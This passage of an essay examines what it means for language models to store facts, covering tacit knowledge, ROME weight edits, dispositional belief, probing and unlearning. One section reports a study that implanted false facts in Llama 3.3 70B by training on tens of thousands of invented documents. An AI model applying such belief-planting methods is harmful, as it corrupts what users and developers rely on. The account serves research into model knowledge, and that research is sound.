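A model could pass every test except the causal one if it stored a separate copy of the answer for each wording and no single part of the model controlled all the copies.

### One cause behind many answers

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) treats this difference between one mechanism and many copies as central to what a model knows. She argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, and that there is preliminary evidence that some do.

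Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge if it consults a written entry, as a database does. It conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, whatever happens inside. Conformity shows very little about how a system works, since a network that distinguishes cats from dogs may conform equally to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to one about slit and round pupils.

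In 1970, W. V. Quine challenged Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. He asked what makes one set of rules the right one if many sets fit what people say and nobody represents any of them explicitly. Davies answers that the right rules correspond to causes inside the system.

He set three requirements:

- *Semantic description*: the inputs and outputs represent something. Questions about Oasis and the names of clubs clearly do.
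- *Causal systematicity*: where inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one component helps to produce all those outputs. Whether we ask where Oasis first played or where they made their debut, the same component must contribute to the answer "the Boardwalk".
- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs share a property that engages this component, such as a unit that is active whenever the question is about Oasis.

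The second requirement excludes a network that has memorised each question and answer as a separate pair. Such a network may give the same answers as one with a common cause, but an intervention should distinguish the two. Changing a common cause should change the answers to all the questions about the gig, while changing one memorised pair should change only that pair's answer.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations could not have tacit knowledge, because they fail the third requirement. For example, they have no fixed symbol for coffee, because the pattern of activation for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no property, nothing ensures that both inputs engage the same component, so the network fails the second requirement too.

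Budding replies that the shared property need not be identical. A transformer's embeddings place words with similar meanings close together, and she argues that this closeness is enough to make the model process similar inputs in similar ways.

As evidence that this happens, she cites the high scores of ROME's edits on reworded prompts and on similar subjects. These scores are roughly what one would expect if the edited MLP layer contained a common cause, though both would be 100% in a fully systematic network. Budding's doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, adds criteria from James Woodward's account of causal explanation and examines two methods of intervention, but still calls the evidence preliminary.

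She cautions that the scores are imperfect and that, in superposed storage, a change meant for one fact may affect others. She adds that a common cause may extend over several layers, and that the results of Hase and colleagues suggest causal tracing may not locate it reliably.

I think the best objection is that an edit adds something to the network, so its effects need not reveal what was there before. Consider "Oasis played their first gig at" and "Oasis made their debut at". A token's vector can't depend on later tokens, so the vector for "Oasis" is identical in both sentences at every layer. ROME changes what the network adds to that vector, and the rest of the network can use the change in both sentences. The edit could therefore change both answers together even if the original model had memorised the two sentences separately and combined the name with the wording only in later layers.

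The identical vector also supports Budding's view, because it meets Davies's original requirement for such sentences without any appeal to closeness. But the model uses the same vector for every fact about Oasis, including their home city and their singer, so the vector is not a cause specific to the first gig. To find a specific cause, researchers would have to change the model's answer about the venue in every wording while leaving its answer about the home city unchanged. The specificity score that Budding cites instead measures whether the model's answers about *other* subjects stay the same.

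Her argument does show that distributed representation doesn't rule out tacit knowledge. Whether a particular model has tacit knowledge of the Boardwalk is still open, and may depend on which questions we group together. Edits work in only one direction, so a model's answers to questions in one direction may have a common cause, while its answers in the other direction have a different one or none.

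### Associations as dispositional beliefs

Budding leaves aside whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in the ordinary sense. Philosophers usually connect ordinary knowledge with belief, and people have many beliefs that they are not thinking about. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of believing that Paris is the capital of France while asleep. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, in contrast to an occurrent belief, which is active at the time.

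Beckmann suggests that features active while a neural network processes an input correspond to occurrent beliefs, and that associations in the weights correspond to dispositional ones. Chalmers had already matched occurrent attitudes to activations and dispositional attitudes to weights. Beckmann adds a mechanism, which consists of links such as the one from Michael Jordan to basketball, but he leaves the details for later work.

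*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes features similarly. We can tell that a model has a feature from its activations, but the weights dispose the model to activate it.

This gives the dispositional sense of storage a physical basis. But a link between two features is not a belief that something is the case. Chalmers notes that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, a link from Oasis to the Boardwalk could be part of the claim that the band first played there, rehearsed there, or never played there. The models edited to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue also gave English after "is not", so they may have held little more than such a link.

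Many philosophers also think that belief requires more than a readiness to answer questions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition, which says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. For example, someone who believes that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk and wants to visit the sites of their gigs in chronological order will start there.

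Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested for these wider effects by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged its answers, for example by having a second model argue against the false fact over four turns.

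The results depended on how they had implanted the facts. When they stated a fact in the prompt, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. When they edited the weights with AlphaEdit, the model did poorly on both kinds of test, though such edits often succeeded for one aspect of a fact. Training on 40,000 invented documents that supported the fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, worked much better. Most of these facts influenced related tasks and held up when challenged, but blatantly false ones held up less well.

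A model trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. The model had some of the dispositions of a believer and lacked others, so the question of whether it really believed the law may have no useful answer.

Millière and Buckner report a related worry, that models' answers vary too much between prompts to reflect stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by inferring a single number from a model's outputs, interpreting it as a degree of belief, and using it to predict responses to new prompts. They conclude that belief is a useful description of highly capable models, and that predictability generally increases with capability. This is good evidence of consistent behaviour, but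 we can't tell from it whether the consistency comes from one association in the weights, as we would expect from Beckmann's suggestion.

Others reject the vocabulary altogether. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object that attributing knowledge to language models treats them as agents when they are only models. By comparison, a tide table contains the time of high water but doesn't know when to launch a boat. Goldstein and Levinstein are less dismissive in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, finding strong evidence that language models represent the world internally but inconclusive evidence that they have robust dispositions to act.

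Even if the sceptics are right about knowledge and belief, they may be wrong about storage. A tide table, for example, stores the times of the tides without knowing anything.

### What researchers mean when they count, edit, probe or delete

| Work | What researchers usually observe | Sense of "stored" |
|---|---|---|
| Counting bits | The model predicts the data better than a reference model does | Informational |
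| Counting facts | The model completes a passage or answers several questions | Behavioural or robust |
| Editing | A change to the weights alters one answer and spares others | Causal |
| Probing | A simple classifier reads the answer from the activations | Informational, but about activations |
| Deleting | The model stops giving the answer | Behavioural, though the aim is often to remove information |

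A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Millière and Buckner use grammatical number to explain how to check this. If a classifier can tell from the activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular, the activations contain that information. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to remove it and see whether the model starts producing the wrong verb form. For the Oasis question, they would have to alter the part of the activations that the probe reads as "the Boardwalk" and see whether the answer changes to match.

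Probes can also detect something other than what researchers intended. Millière and Buckner describe experiments by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes trained to identify true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes may have learned to recognise simple positive sentences of the kind found on Wikipedia. Even a reliable probe detects what the network has computed for one input, and the network may have derived that from several stored facts.

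Confusing the behavioural and informational senses of "stored" can do harm when the goal is deletion. Suppose a company wants to remove someone's home address from a model. It trains the model until it no longer gives the address, then announces that the address is gone. The company has tested only the model's behaviour, but its announcement is a claim about the information in the weights. The experiments in which old answers survived an edit or further training give good reason to doubt that the claim follows from the test.

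The training could even make the address easier to find, as with the Boardwalk's abnormally low probability. A better test would compare the model with one that had never seen the address, using reworded questions, multiple choice, probes and the probabilities of all plausible addresses. If the two models differed, the weights would probably still hold information about the address. If they didn't, the company would have much better evidence of deletion, though some untried method might still recover the address.
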